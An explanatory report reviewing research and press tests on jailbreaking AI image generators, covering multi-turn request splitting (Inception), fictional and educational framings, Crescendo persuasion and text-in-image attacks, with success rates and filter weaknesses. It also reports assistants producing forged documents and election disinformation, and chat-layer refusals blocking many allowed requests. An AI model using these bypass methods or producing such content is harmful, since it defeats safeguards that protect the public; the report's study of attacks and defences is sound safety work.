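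- VSRMem, short for vector-store-retriever memory, converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the messages closest in meaning to the current one. In the researchers' tests it retrieved only five, so it could miss something important.

Inception divides a forbidden request along its grammatical structure, so that each message contains a phrase that has meaning on its own. When the filter blocks a phrase, a language model expands it into a longer description, which Inception then divides. This repeats until every piece passes the filter or the attacker reaches a query limit.

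For the main test, Zhao and colleagues used the 100 forbidden requests from the DACA study, with BufferMem as the memory and both OpenAI tools as filters. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the pictures were unsafe. Inception succeeded with 32.3 percent of the requests. The best earlier method, SneakyPrompt, which searches for substitutes for blocked words, succeeded with 12.3 percent and needed almost three times as many queries. On a second set of 30 requests, Inception reached 28.7 percent and DACA 16.7 percent. On 1,000 requests from a third, larger collection, Inception reached 26.8 percent and DACA 9.2 percent.

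These comparisons mix the effect of using several messages with the effect of good rewriting. A smaller experiment on the 30-request set separates them better. When a language model rewrote each request without dividing it, the success rate fell from 28.7 to 16.7 percent. Dividing the requests into chunks of equal length gave a rate of 18.3 percent. Extra messages therefore helped mainly when each one carried a meaningful part of the scene.

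Research on text models is consistent with this. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a review of multi-turn attacks, found in controlled tests that success depended more on how attackers organised their intent across messages than on the length of the conversation or the number of queries. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared the components of such attacks under fixed conditions and found that the way an attack generated its messages accounted for most of the variation in success.

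Using GPT-4o as the judge probably didn't inflate Inception's results. When the team checked its labels against those of three of the paper's authors, GPT-4o had never labelled a safe picture unsafe and had caught 93.7 percent of the unsafe ones. But the team discarded pictures on which the three disagreed, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o judges borderline pictures. An attack that partly softens a scene is likely to produce many of those.

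### Why the attack fails

Inception still failed on about two thirds of the requests in the main test, and Zhao and colleagues describe two reasons. The first is that the attacker runs out of queries. A violent act may have to be split into many small pieces before none of them looks violent, and with a limit of five queries, at least one piece often remains explicit enough for the input filter to block.

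In the second failure, every piece passes the filters and the memory combines the pieces, but the original meaning has weakened or shifted along the way. In one case, a request for a picture of one person beating another produced a scene of mild dominance with no violence.

Finer pieces are more likely to pass the filter, but they give the system less to reconstruct the scene from. The formula with H and ω omits this trade-off, so it implies that an attacker can always succeed by adding messages. A company could in principle exploit the trade-off by making its per-message filter stricter. Attackers would then have to split their requests more finely and would get blurrier pictures, but honest users would also get more refusals.

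Zhao and colleagues found that a more obvious remedy, checking the combined memory before drawing, lowered Inception's success rate by only a few percentage points. They explain that the memory may contain the pieces but not the plain word that a filter would recognise. The bear picture would be easier to stop because its pieces openly name the beer and the car.

### Does a better memory make the system easier to attack?

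Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems with more effective memory are more vulnerable, because they capture the user's intent more accurately even when that intent is malicious. This would be awkward for companies, which want their assistants to remember more. The argument makes sense, but the paper's numbers don't consistently support it.

In the text, the researchers report that Inception succeeded with 40 percent of the 30-request set when the system used BufferMem and 30 percent when it used SummaryMem, a gap equivalent to only three requests. Their main results table gives 28.7 percent for BufferMem on the same set, which is lower than the figure for SummaryMem. The two BufferMem figures may come from different settings, but the main table uses what the paper describes as its standard setup.

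The results for re-use, in which the researchers sent the finished messages again, put SummaryMem first on both sets:

| Memory | Re-use success, 100 requests | Re-use success, 30 requests |
|---|---|---|
| BufferMem | 26.3% | 21.3% |
| SummaryMem | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| VSRMem | 18.7% | 18.0% |

The researchers also measured how well each memory preserved the meaning of a request. On the 30-request set, VSRMem scored 0.801 and SummaryMem 0.755, where 1 means a perfect match. VSRMem was still clearly harder to attack, so better memory doesn't always mean more risk. The safest interpretation is that retrieving only a few messages made re-used attacks less reliable. The evidence doesn't show whether a full transcript or a summary is riskier.

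### Which generators did the commercial tests reach?

Zhao and colleagues developed their messages on VisionFlow, then sent them to three commercial assistants. They compared Inception with SneakyPrompt and with Chain of Attack, a multi-turn method for text models that they had adapted for pictures. This report uses the researchers' names for the systems.

| System | Inception | SneakyPrompt | Adapted Chain of Attack |
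|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (with ChatGPT 5) | 48.0% | 18.7% | 9.3% |
| Imagen (with Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 52.3% | 21.7% | 12.0% |
| Aurora (with Grok 3) | 56.7% | 27.3% | 17.7% |

Oddly, all three methods did better against commercial products than in the main simulated test. This may be because the researchers sent only messages that had already worked on VisionFlow, which would have given the commercial test a favourable sample. The commercial systems may also have been better at putting the scene back together. With Inception, the pictures from the ChatGPT system had a similarity of 0.816 to the target picture, compared with 0.636 in the simulation. A chat model that is good at working out what a user means could make this kind of attack more effective.

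The first label is probably wrong, because ChatGPT moved from DALL·E 3 to native image generation in March 2025, months before GPT-5 was released. *PC²* (2026), a study of political pictures, tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and states that all three used gpt-image-1, the developer name for OpenAI's native image model at the time. Unless Zhao and colleagues deliberately selected an older DALL·E option, their 48.0 percent is a result for gpt-image-1. The Gemini label is also uncertain, because Google released its native Nano Banana model in August 2025 and the test may have come before or after the switch.

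If the label is wrong, the result would be more relevant to current products, since it would show that splitting a request also works on a native generator. But the researchers' explanation of why the attack works would be weaker, because VisionFlow imitates a system in which a memory sends text to a separate diffusion model. None of the three systems is current in late 2026.

### Persuading a model and directing a picture

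Multi-turn attacks on text models usually rely on gradual persuasion. The best-known example is Crescendo, which *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) tested on several chat assistants. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a general topic, then asks for a little more each time, referring back to the model's answers. In manual tests, with up to four attempts per task, Crescendo succeeded on nearly every combination of task and system. People are particularly good at such attacks. *AMT-X* (2026) cites research in which human attackers succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against defences that had kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10 percent.

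Zhao and colleagues argue that this approach fails on image generators because they have no persona that a story could influence. A diffusion model also uses cross-attention, which lets every word of the text influence the picture. A long story about a chemistry class is only background to the final question in a text conversation, but in an image prompt, the classroom, the teacher and the students may all end up in the picture, and the forbidden part becomes blurred or disappears.

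Their evidence is that the adapted Chain of Attack performed poorly, reaching 4.7 percent in the main simulated test and 9.3 percent on the ChatGPT system. Its pictures from the ChatGPT system were also less similar to the target than Inception's, scoring 0.481 against 0.816. These results fit the idea that extra context changes the picture.

But the test put persuasion at a disadvantage. VisionFlow has filters, a memory and a generator, but no chat model that decides whether to help, so a persuasive story could not help the attack and could still clutter the prompt. Chain of Attack also normally adapts each message to the target's last reply. The commercial systems do have a chat model that it could have influenced, but if the researchers replayed messages from the simulation on them, as they did with Inception, the attack could not adapt to that model's replies.

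Russinovich and colleagues first used Crescendo to get ChatGPT and Gemini to write forbidden content, then asked for a picture to accompany it. Both systems drew pictures that they would have refused if asked directly. The paper gives only selected examples and no success rate for pictures, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

The two findings are compatible if the chat model decides what the generator receives. In the Crescendo test, persuasion worked on the chat model, which could then send the generator a short, clear description without the earlier conversation. With BufferMem, the generator receives the whole conversation, so the blurring should be worst there. The two methods also target different parts of the system, since persuasion makes the chat model more willing to start a drawing, while splitting keeps a filter from recognising the request.

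### Does the claim hold for native generators?

One of the researchers' two reasons is much weaker for a native system. If the same multimodal model holds the conversation and draws the picture, a user can try to persuade the model that draws. The cross-attention argument is also weaker, because a model trained on conversations has had to learn which parts are background and which are instructions. Irrelevant details from the conversation could still influence a picture generated autoregressively, unless the chat model leaves them out when it calls the drawing tool.

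The ChatGPT system's label is doubtful, but if the system did use gpt-image-1, the adapted text attack's 9.3 percent came from a native generator, which gives the claim some support. However, one automated attack, probably replayed without adaptation, is weak evidence about what a patient person could achieve.

The evidence on newer systems is more about editing than persuasion. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *UniSAFE* that four-turn editing produced harmful pictures more often than a single request did on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, but less often on the open models they tested both ways. This is possibly because the weaker models lose track of the scene over several steps, much as in Inception's second failure, while the commercial ones do not. If so, the blurring that Zhao and colleagues describe is a limitation of particular systems and may lessen as they improve.

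A model that resists persuasion in text doesn't necessarily seem to resist a request split across several messages. *Automating Deception* (2025) tested five-message attacks that begin with small requests and escalate. Including the conversation history raised their success rate on GPT models by as much as 32 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly immune. Inception reported a 52.3 percent success rate on an assistant with the same chat model. The studies used different requests and measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Even so, the contrast is what one would expect if Gemini had learned to detect conversations drifting towards a forbidden answer, since Inception's messages don't need to drift that way.

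Li and colleagues argue that checking messages one at a time is inherently insufficient against multi-turn attacks, and that some attacks can be detected only by checking a whole conversation or several linked conversations. Linked conversations are especially relevant to pictures because a user can save an unfinished picture and upload it to a new conversation, where the assistant has the image but not the requests behind it. A check on the new conversation then has to be based on the picture itself and the next edit the user requests.

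## Why does a stated purpose, such as fiction or teaching, change what gets drawn?

A framing adds a stated purpose, role or setting to a request as a reason for drawing the picture. It can describe the whole forbidden picture in one message, whereas a multi-turn attack keeps that picture out of any single message. A user might say that a battlefield scene is for a graphic novel, or that a Nazi flag is for a history lesson. Such explanations work partly because the companies intend them to. A history teacher and a neo-Nazi may ask for the same flag, and a system that ignored their reasons would have to refuse both or serve both.

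### What the companies allow in context

In the March 2025 addendum, OpenAI generally allows violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts. It tries to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence "in certain contexts", which it does not specify. It allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or otherwise neutral contexts, as long as the user does not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda.

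OpenAI concedes that it is hard to distinguish harmful graphic violence from violence shown for creative, educational or documentary reasons. It chose to be more permissive in such edge cases than it had been with DALL·E, while taking extra care with users who may be under 18. A harmful purpose can also be impossible to detect from the request. For example, a picture that looks like a harmless joke to a stranger may be bullying to the one person who understands it. OpenAI asks people to report such abuse afterwards.

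Google gives fiction less weight than OpenAI does. Its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* rules out sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", including excessive blood and gore. But Google also considers context, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. A novelist who wants a gory scene can't rely on its being fictional, but might still argue that it is art. The two companies' rules may differ less in practice than in wording, since OpenAI also restricts realistic gore.

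Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lets the company make exceptions to its rules for users, at its discretion, for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced the new wording, also mentions journalistic and academic uses. Google stated there that the update did not change how it enforced the policy, so it had presumably made such exceptions before.

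The policy also forbids users to manipulate the model into breaking the rules, which seems to cover inventing a reason. Several of its bans on misinformation apply only when the user acts "in order to deceive". Suppose two people ask for a mock news broadcast, one for a class on spotting fakes and the other to spread a rumour. The pictures could be identical, but only the second person would have broken that rule. An image-layer check that examines only the picture can't distinguish the two cases.

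### How much an unverifiable reason is worth

The chat model can't check whether a user really teaches history. It can only treat the claim as evidence, and the claim is informative only if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones do. In terms of probability:

odds that the user is honest, given the reason = odds beforehand × P(reason | honest) / P(reason | dishonest)

Suppose that of every 100 people who ask for a certain violent scene, 90 have a harmless purpose and 10 do not, so the odds that a request is harmless are 9 to 1. If half of the honest users mention a school lesson but only one in ten of the others does, the mention multiplies the odds by five, to 45 to 1. But if all ten dishonest users learn to mention a lesson, the odds for someone who gives this reason fall to 4.5 to 1, which is worse than the 9 to 1 the chat model would have without knowing the reason.

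This logic applies even if a chat model never does the calculation. An explanation that helps at first becomes less useful as attackers copy it, and honest users who keep giving it may face more suspicion than before. Developers can't solve this by teaching the model a list of good reasons, because attackers can learn the list too.

The odds also don't measure how much damage a dishonest user could do. At 45 to 1, it is reasonable to draw a wounded soldier, because one more such picture does little harm even if the user is dishonest. The same odds would be a poor basis for drawing a working weapon design.

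### The cost of being strict

OpenAI tested its safeguards against violent, abusive and hateful pictures, first with only the checks around the generator, then with the chat model's own refusals added. The table shows how the added refusals affected the two measures introduced earlier, "not_unsafe" and "not_overrefuse", where 1 is a perfect score.

| Test conversations | Safeguards | Avoided violations | Accepted allowed requests |
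|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers (1,266) | Checks only | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| Human testers (1,266) | Checks and chat refusals | 0.952 | 0.795 |
| Automated (1,627) | Checks only | 0.959 | 0.889 |
| Automated (1,627) | Checks and chat refusals | 0.968 | 0.821 |

On the conversations from human testers, the chat model's refusals cut the rate of violations from 8.6 to 4.8 percent, but the rate at which the system refused allowed requests rose from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. That is a serious drawback, although we can't calculate how many more allowed requests the system refused for each violation it prevented, because OpenAI does not state how many of the examples were requests that the system should have accepted.

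The chat model added many wrong refusals, even though it has the whole conversation and should be the best judge of a user's purpose. This is partly because a refusal by any layer stops the picture, so an extra layer can only add refusals and can't undo another layer's mistaken one. The chat model could still have added fewer wrong refusals if it had used the context well.

The addendum has no exception for fiction or teaching when the content is erotic. For these requests, the chat model's refusals lowered correct acceptance much less, from 0.912 to 0.884 on the human testers' conversations. This fits the idea that the chat model performs worst where the rules depend on context, but the two sets of requests may differ in other ways. OpenAI gives no separate scores for requests with a stated purpose.

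Most users would not have seen a refusal rate of 20 percent. The human testers were trying to get around the safeguards, so their conversations were probably concentrated near the boundary between allowed and prohibited requests. On prompts that resembled real use, across all categories, the chat model's refusals had almost no effect on how often acceptable prompts were accepted.

### Fiction, teaching, work and assigned roles

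A fictional framing suggests to the chat model that the violence is imaginary, which under OpenAI's rule is a reason to go ahead. Part of the framing usually also reaches the picture. If a user asks for a page from a graphic novel, the chat model will probably pass on the drawing style, costumes and setting, and the result will look invented. Zhao and colleagues argued that the long stories in text jailbreaks dilute what the attacker wanted, and fiction may do the same to pictures. Realistic film stills and satire about real people are harder cases, because someone who sees such a picture outside the chat may not realise it began as fiction.

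A stated teaching purpose matters most for symbols, because their meaning depends on their surroundings. If a swastika is shown in a museum case with a critical caption, the educational purpose is visible in the picture, and an image-layer check can take that into account. A swastika on a plain background looks the same whether a teacher or a recruiter asked for it. A teaching purpose does little to change the danger of instructions, since a diagram for building a weapon works equally well if the user calls it a lesson. OpenAI's addendum accordingly has no educational exception for pictures that give instructions for illicit activities.

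In a professional framing, the user claims a role such as journalist, nurse or researcher. The claim is more about the user's competence and accountability than about the picture, and it may not visibly change the picture. If it does, the picture probably becomes plainer and more accurate, as in a clinical view of a wound. A check for sensational gore may then be less likely to flag it. A sentence typed into a chat doesn't verify the user's profession, though companies could in principle do so.

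Assigning a role means telling the chat model to act as somebody else, such as an expert with a particular task. This doesn't tell the model why the user wants the picture, and neither company's published exceptions cover role assignment. If an assigned role works, it works by changing how the model behaves, not by supplying a reason accepted under the policy. The role also has no obvious place in the picture, because the generator needs a description of the scene, not of the assistant.

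When a user gives a reason for an image, such as fiction or teaching, the chat model may leave that reason out of its call to the drawing tool. If it sends only the scene, a prompt-layer check receives a violent description without its justification and may block a request that the policy allows. If it also sends the reason, an attacker's false explanation can influence that check as well as the chat model. OpenAI's addendum does not specify how much of the user's explanation reaches the tool.

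### A test that combined several framings

The largest reported effect comes from *UnifiedAttack*, in which Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to get harmful text and a matching harmful picture from the same request. They assembled 495 requests in seven categories, including hate speech, physical harm and sexual content. They drew 403 from an existing safety benchmark, keeping only requests for which a picture would add to the harm. They wrote the other 92 themselves, all about disinformation such as forged documents and staged evidence.

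One attack assigns the model a role, presents the request as research or fiction, and includes examples of compliant answers. It also makes the model write a harmless-looking plan before producing anything else. Its designers expect the model to follow its own plan, even when it would have refused a direct request.

They offer a simple formula for why the framing gets past a filter. If h(P) is the list of numbers that represents a prompt P inside the model, the probability of rejection is

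σ(w · h(P))

where w is the direction that the filter associates with harm and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A long, harmless context shifts h(P) away from that direction and so lowers the probability. Luo and colleagues present this as an intuition. They had no access to the commercial models' internal numbers and did not measure the shift.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was the only judge. It scored refusals 0 and rated the severity of all other answers from 0 to 10, based on how much real harm the answer could do, how usable its instructions were and how much the picture added. A score of 4 or more counted as a success. The table compares the attack with the researchers' baseline, which was apparently the plain request.

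| Model | All requests, baseline | All requests, attack | Sexual content, baseline | Sexual content, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 97.6% | 18.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7% | 66.3% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 89.9% | 37.5% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 88.9% | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 80.4% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

Such large increases on five models are unlikely to be due to chance. But Luo and colleagues tested the role, the research or fictional setting, the examples and the planning step only together, so their results don't show that a stated purpose caused the increases. The planning step or the examples may have caused most of the increase.

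A framing does not make every forbidden request easier. The attack lowered the success rate for sexual content on GPT-4.1 and on BAGEL, an openly available model that both reads and draws. This category had only 32 requests, so the drop amounts to six requests on GPT-4.1 and two on BAGEL, and the second could easily be chance. If the drop on GPT-4.1 is real, the attack may have turned explicit requests into dry, analytical answers, which the judge then scored as less severe.

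Luo and colleagues conclude that models with better reasoning are often the most susceptible because they follow a plan more consistently. Their table offers little support for this. GPT-4.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, resisted the attack much better than GPT-4o, and the two Gemini models were almost equally susceptible.

### Who drew the pictures for GPT-4.1?

Luo and colleagues describe each system as a language model that writes a text and a description of the picture, followed by a "visual decoder" that draws from the description. GPT-4.1 can take in images but cannot produce them, so the decoder that drew the pictures in its column must have been a separate model, which they do not name.

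The GPT-4.1 result therefore mainly measures how willing a language model is to write harmful text and a harmful picture description. This still matters for chat assistants, where a language model also sends text to a drawing tool. But a researcher who connects GPT-4.1 to their own generator may bypass the checks that OpenAI puts around ChatGPT's pictures, so the result is weak evidence of what a ChatGPT user would have received.

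The other commercial columns are uncertain too. "Gemini 2.5" could mean Google's general language model or the image model based on it, better known as Nano Banana, and the two could respond differently to the same framing. GPT-4o can generate images natively, but the paper doesn't specify whether the tests used that ability. It is reasonably clear only for BAGEL that one model produced both the text and the picture. BAGEL's overall rate rose from 44.0 to 80.4 percent, so the package worked on at least one model that generates its own images.

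The scoring also makes it hard to tell how far framings change what gets drawn, because the judge gave one score to the text and picture together. Two of its three criteria can be met by text alone, so an answer with detailed instructions and a bland illustration could still reach the threshold of 4. Measuring the effect on the pictures would have required scoring them separately.

### What journalists and watchdogs found

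In one of the clearest cases of a framing changing the outcome, ChatGPT suggested the framing itself. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, described the case in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. His team asked ChatGPT for a document from a federal agency that appeared to prove a cover-up of election fraud. ChatGPT, in what Norden thought was its "thinking" mode, refused but offered to make a joke version from an invented department, marked as fake. The team accepted, then switched to the faster "instant" mode and asked it to remove the marking and insert the real department's name, which it did within seconds.

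The joke version was a sensible safe completion because its harmlessness was visible in the picture. But the next edit removed the parts that made it harmless. The instant mode should have been able to recognise the result as a forged government document, whatever the earlier purpose. Norden gave this as a single example, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

The same study suggests that stating a harmful purpose can trigger a refusal that giving no purpose would avoid. The team asked several chatbots to write a hundred image prompts in support of election conspiracy theories. Most refused on the grounds that this would help spread deception. Grok wrote the prompts, and some of its answers included a note that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. When the team entered the prompts into image tools, every tool produced at least some deceptive pictures.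 Writing a hundred prompts is a different task from drawing one picture, so the comparison is imperfect, but someone who wants a deceptive picture may do better to give no reason than to invent a good one.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro illustrated false claims without being given a purpose. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, turned 30 false claims that had recently circulated online into short, standard requests. The model illustrated all 30 at the first attempt. In three cases it added convincing details that were not in the request, such as the name of a real company director. A stated purpose could not have raised the success rate in this test, because it was already 100 percent. Similarly, between 40 and 61 percent of the disinformation requests in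 the UnifiedAttack study succeeded without the attack.

Small changes in wording can succeed where a plain request fails. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* reported on a test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, in which ChatGPT produced most of the fake news content requested, sometimes after minor adjustments to the prompt. In one case it refused to write the misleading text but still made the picture. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, repeated CORRECTIV's warning that other prompts or news outlets could give different results. Neither report isolates the effect of a particular framing, so it is unclear whether a better reason or merely a second attempt made the difference.

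Two tests with political candidates, one before OpenAI relaxed its ban on pictures of public figures and one after, had very different results. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, asked ChatGPT Plus and three other services for misleading election pictures. ChatGPT Plus blocked every request for a picture of a candidate, according to Inc.'s *Watchdog Group Says OpenAI and Microsoft AI Tools Can Create Election Misinformation*.

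Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) reported that in October 2026 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT Images 2.5 for incriminating pictures of 20 congressional candidates, ten from each main party, and received 16 of them. NewsGuard does not seem to have needed an elaborate excuse for any of the 16. One showed a Senate candidate at a party with a convicted sex offender, although there is no evidence that they ever met. The two tests used different requests and generators, and 20 requests is a small sample, so the change of rule may not explain the whole difference.

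OpenAI has stopped relying on the user's purpose for one kind of election picture. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) quotes a May 2026 rule under which ChatGPT produces cartoon-like illustrations when users request scenes of election interference or scenes that may discourage voting. The reporter asked for a photorealistic picture of someone stuffing ballots into a drop box and got an illustration. A second request for realism produced only a more polished illustration. The Brennan Center got similar cartoons when it asked the standard version of ChatGPT for photographs of election fraud, according to Infobae.

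With this approach, the picture itself shows that the scene is imaginary, so a satirist can still use it to make a point, but it is poor evidence for a lie. The approach also treats honest users as possible liars, so a documentary maker who needs a realistic reconstruction gets a cartoon too. The rule covers events at the polls but not smears against named people. Infobae suggests that this difference in subject, together with NewsGuard's use of the newer generator, may explain why one test produced cartoons and the other convincing photographs.

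## What changes when the harm lies in words written inside the picture?

A false election scene is poor evidence when drawn as a cartoon, but a poster with the wrong polling date misleads voters in any style. Current image models can render the text on such a poster clearly, and they can also produce an invoice, a news page or a numbered set of instructions. The harm in these pictures comes from their text, and often nothing in them looks violent or sexual.

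### Why ordinary checks miss written harm

The opening hours on the bakery's poster are characters in the conversation, where a text filter can process them directly, but in the finished poster they are coloured pixels in the shape of characters. A filter on the assistant's written replies receives only the sentence that accompanies the picture, perhaps "Here is your poster". A classifier trained on nudity or gore receives the picture, but that training does little to teach it to distinguish one sentence from another.

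A prompt-layer check can still catch harmful words that the user typed, but it is less useful when the generator composes them. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls the second case an inscriptive jailbreak, as opposed to a depictive one, which aims at a harmful scene. A user might ask for an explanatory chart in one line and receive several paragraphs. Unless a prompt rewriter drafted those paragraphs beforehand, they first appear in the image, so only an image-layer check can assess them.

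Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *TYPO*, sent Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image model 400 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test collection, asking for each once as text and once as a picture containing text. The model complied more often with the picture version in all eight categories, by an average of 43.8 percentage points.

That gap probably overstates the danger. The researchers only sorted the responses into refusals and compliance, and the model could follow their image instruction by printing the forbidden request itself, which does much less harm than printing an answer to it.

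The study's main experiment avoids this problem because GPT-5 rated how severe and usable each picture's content was, from 0 to 5, and only a 4 or higher counted as a success. With plain requests, GPT-Image-2 never reached that score and Nano Banana Pro reached it 12 to 15 percent of the time. An automated search over wordings and layouts raised the rate to between 91 and 97 percent on all four commercial models tested.

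AutoDAN-Turbo, an older attack designed for text models, averaged 81 percent. Inception, the multi-turn attack on image generators, averaged between 24 and 28 percent. Getting a model to write forbidden text in a picture may therefore be more like jailbreaking a text model than like getting it to draw a forbidden scene. But Xie and colleagues reached the models through APIs, so ChatGPT's chat model had no chance to refuse.

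### Offensive words on a sign

The simplest written harm is a single slur or insult. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToxicBench, a set of prompts that ask for pictures containing offensive or sexually explicit words. All five generators examined in the paper drew such words.

They ran three detectors on the pictures. Two, the Multiheaded Detector and the Stable Diffusion filter, look for unsafe scenes. The third combines optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into text, with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic language. The table gives the share of pictures each detector caught.

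| Generator | Multiheaded Detector | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16.2% | 46.5% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 14.0% | 33.2% | 76.4% |
| Infinity | 9.7% | 31.2% | 64.8% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SDXL | 6.6% | 27.5% | 49.7% |

The two scene detectors missed most of the pictures. The Stable Diffusion filter did better because it uses CLIP, which learned something about lettering from its training on pictures and captions.

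Detoxify flagged every offensive word when given it as typed text, so the misses in the last column must come from errors in drawing the word or in reading it back from the picture. A small spelling error can hide an insult from a classifier that a person still recognises at once. However, weak generators sometimes garble words beyond recognition, so some of the SDXL pictures counted as misses probably contained no readable insult. A generator that spells better is more capable of written harm, but that harm is also easier to detect.

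Kumar and colleagues also tried to remove the generators' ability to write offensive words. One existing method, AURA, dampens the parts of a network that are active when it produces toxic text. Another, Safe-CLIP, retrains the component that interprets the prompt. Both mostly made the generators worse at spelling, whether or not the words were offensive. AURA raised a measure of how far the lettering strayed from the requested words by 2.56 for offensive words and 2.20 for harmless ones, while Safe-CLIP raised it by 2.77 and 2.75.

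The team had more success retraining the component that interprets prompts on pairs of offensive words and similarly spelled harmless ones. That fix requires a separate text encoder of the kind diffusion models use, and the researchers say it does not directly apply to newer autoregressive models. For chat assistants, the results are only of historical interest, because the team tested none and all five generators it used date from early 2025 or before.

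### Harmless words on a harmless picture

A photograph of poisonous mushrooms breaks no rule, and neither do the words "Delicious in soup", but as a label on the photograph, those words become advice that could kill somebody. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied such combinations in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*. "Pragmatic" here refers to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that deals with how context changes the meaning of words.

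GPT-4 wrote the test prompts, which covered 26 kinds of policy violation. The researchers removed every prompt in which the picture or the words were unsafe on their own, then kept the strongest tenth of the rest. This left 1,400 prompts: 500 on hate speech, 400 on physical harm, 300 on fraud and 200 on pornography. Nine generators drew all of them, and GPT-4o judged the pictures.

The share of unsafe pictures ranged from 7.4 percent to 69.1 percent. The table shows six of the nine generators and how often their lettering matched at least part of the requested text.

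| Generator | Unsafe pictures | Partly correct lettering |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| DALL·E 2 | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 38.2% | 16.4% |
| SDXL | 44.4% | 18.5% |
| DeepFloyd | 59.1% | 37.0% |
| DALL·E 3 | 68.2% | 50.4% |

The generators that spelled better produced more unsafe pictures. Liu and colleagues think the ability to render text causes the weakness, and the table supports this, although the generators also differ in other ways. Pictures with misspelled text could still be unsafe because viewers could often guess what it was meant to say. DALL·E 3 spelled the full text correctly in only 8.6 percent of cases.

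The 68.2 percent unsafe rate for DALL·E 3 covers only the pictures that got through OpenAI's filters, which blocked 23.1 percent. Counted against all requests, the unsafe share was about 52 percent. GPT-4o was also an unreliable judge. On 482 pictures, half of them safe, it agreed with human labels 74.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The ranking of the generators is more believable than any single percentage.

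Existing filters barely helped. Liu and colleagues tested them on 7,000 prompts, only a fifth of them unsafe, so a filter that let everything through would have been right 80 percent of the time. Word lists from two commercial services were right slightly less often than that. OpenAI's moderation tool scored between 76.8 and 80.3 percent, depending on the category. Accuracy is a crude measure here, because false alarms can offset the unsafe prompts a filter catches. Still, these scores give a company no reason to install any of the filters for this purpose.

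Image classifiers had a similar problem. The best one, Q16, classified 65.0 percent of the hate speech pictures correctly, while letting every picture through would have been correct for 59.9 percent. A classifier that checks the scene and a filter that checks the words can both work correctly and still pass the mushroom label.

The generators in this study are old, but their larger and newer versions tended to produce more unsafe combinations, so there is little reason to expect the weakness to disappear as models improve.

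### Instructions that have to be right

An insult does harm as soon as someone can read it. Instructions must also be accurate enough to follow, so their danger is harder to measure. A tidy diagram may alarm a layperson even if its mistakes make it useless to a criminal.

OpenAI applies roughly the same policy to illustrated instructions as to written ones. It tries to block advice on weapons, violent wrongdoing and other illicit activities such as theft. In March 2025, OpenAI published these results for GPT-4o's image generation, using the same two measures as for violent pictures.

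| Test conversations | Safeguards | Avoided violations | Accepted allowed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers (25) | Checks only | 0.999 | 0.959 |
| Human testers (25) | Checks and chat refusals | 0.999 | 0.959 |
| Automated (309) | Checks only | 0.972 | 0.974 |
| Automated (309) | Checks and chat refusals | 0.977 | 0.948 |

The scores on the human testers' conversations are high but come from only 25 examples. A system that failed 11 percent of the time would still pass all 25 about once in twenty tries. The 0.999 score is also odd, because each example is worth 0.04, so no simple count out of 25 produces it. OpenAI does not explain how it calculated the figure.

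The automated conversations are better evidence. In them, the chat model's refusals prevented perhaps one or two extra violations, while wrong refusals doubled from 2.6 to 5.2 percent. Even so, the system wrongly refused far fewer requests than it did for violent pictures. Rules about instructions may be easier to apply because they depend less on context.

### OpenAI's tests for biological risk

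A year later, OpenAI took the problem more seriously. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes tests under the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI saw no evidence of meaningful risk in the last two, reasoning that an image model can't write and run code as those would require.

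For biology, testers tried to get infographics and other pictures that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biotoxins. A bioweapons expert assessed the pictures and judged a limited number accurate enough to potentially help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it would use for a model with "High" biological capability, without declaring that this one had reached that level.

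The company wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and had its reasoning monitor apply it to all of the generator's inputs and outputs. If the monitor flags an uploaded picture or a finished one, generation stops. Checking uploads matters for editing, because someone could upload half a diagram and ask the model to complete it.

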